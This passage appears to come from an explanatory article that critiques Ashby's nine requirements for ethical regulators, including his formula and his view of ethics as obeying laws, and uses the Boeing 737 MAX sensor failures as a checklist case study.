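| Influence | Working brakes and steering |
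| Ethics | Rules in order of priority that outrank its goals, such as a minimum passing distance |
| Integrity | Protection against tampering, and a safe mode for faults |
| Transparency | A secure record that shows whether it followed the rules |

The first six make a regulator effective, and the last three make it ethical as well. The third is the law of requisite variety.

As proof that each of his nine requirements is necessary, Ashby invites readers to cover it with a thumb on his diagram and ask whether the system could still be effective or ethical. He argues that the nine are sufficient because he has found no system that needs anything else. If somebody finds a missing requirement, he will add it and make the claim again, whereas a counterexample would refute a mathematical theorem. Ashby's list is a design checklist, and calling it a theorem makes it sound more certain than it is.

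Ashby's formula for effectiveness has a similar problem. It multiplies the first six requirements, so a regulator close to zero on any of them is nearly useless. For an ethical regulator, he subtracts ethics from variety, because rules remove options. "Ethics" in the formula means the number of options the rules remove, but in the list it means having good and clear rules. Ashby also says nobody can calculate meaningful values for the formula.

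He also defines ethical behaviour as following a society's laws and customs, and accepts that a law-abiding machine might obey evil laws like those of Nazi Germany. Such a machine could do terrible things and still pass all nine tests. Under his approach, lawmakers would settle moral dilemmas in advance and publish the answers as software modules. A car that crossed into India, for example, would load rules about cows. This leaves moral decisions to people with the authority to make them, but assumes they can foresee the dilemmas.

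The list is more useful as a checklist. For each requirement, Ashby has evaluators ask how the system could fail, how they could improve it, and whether it is adequate. These 27 questions would probably have exposed the flaw in Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, whose control software relied on a single sensor to tell whether the nose was too high. When a sensor failed in October 2018, the software repeatedly forced the nose down, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. A week later, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines about faulty sensors but let the 737 MAX keep flying. In March 2019 another one crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. The regulator grounded the 737 MAX only then, although it had already had the information that a checklist could have provided.
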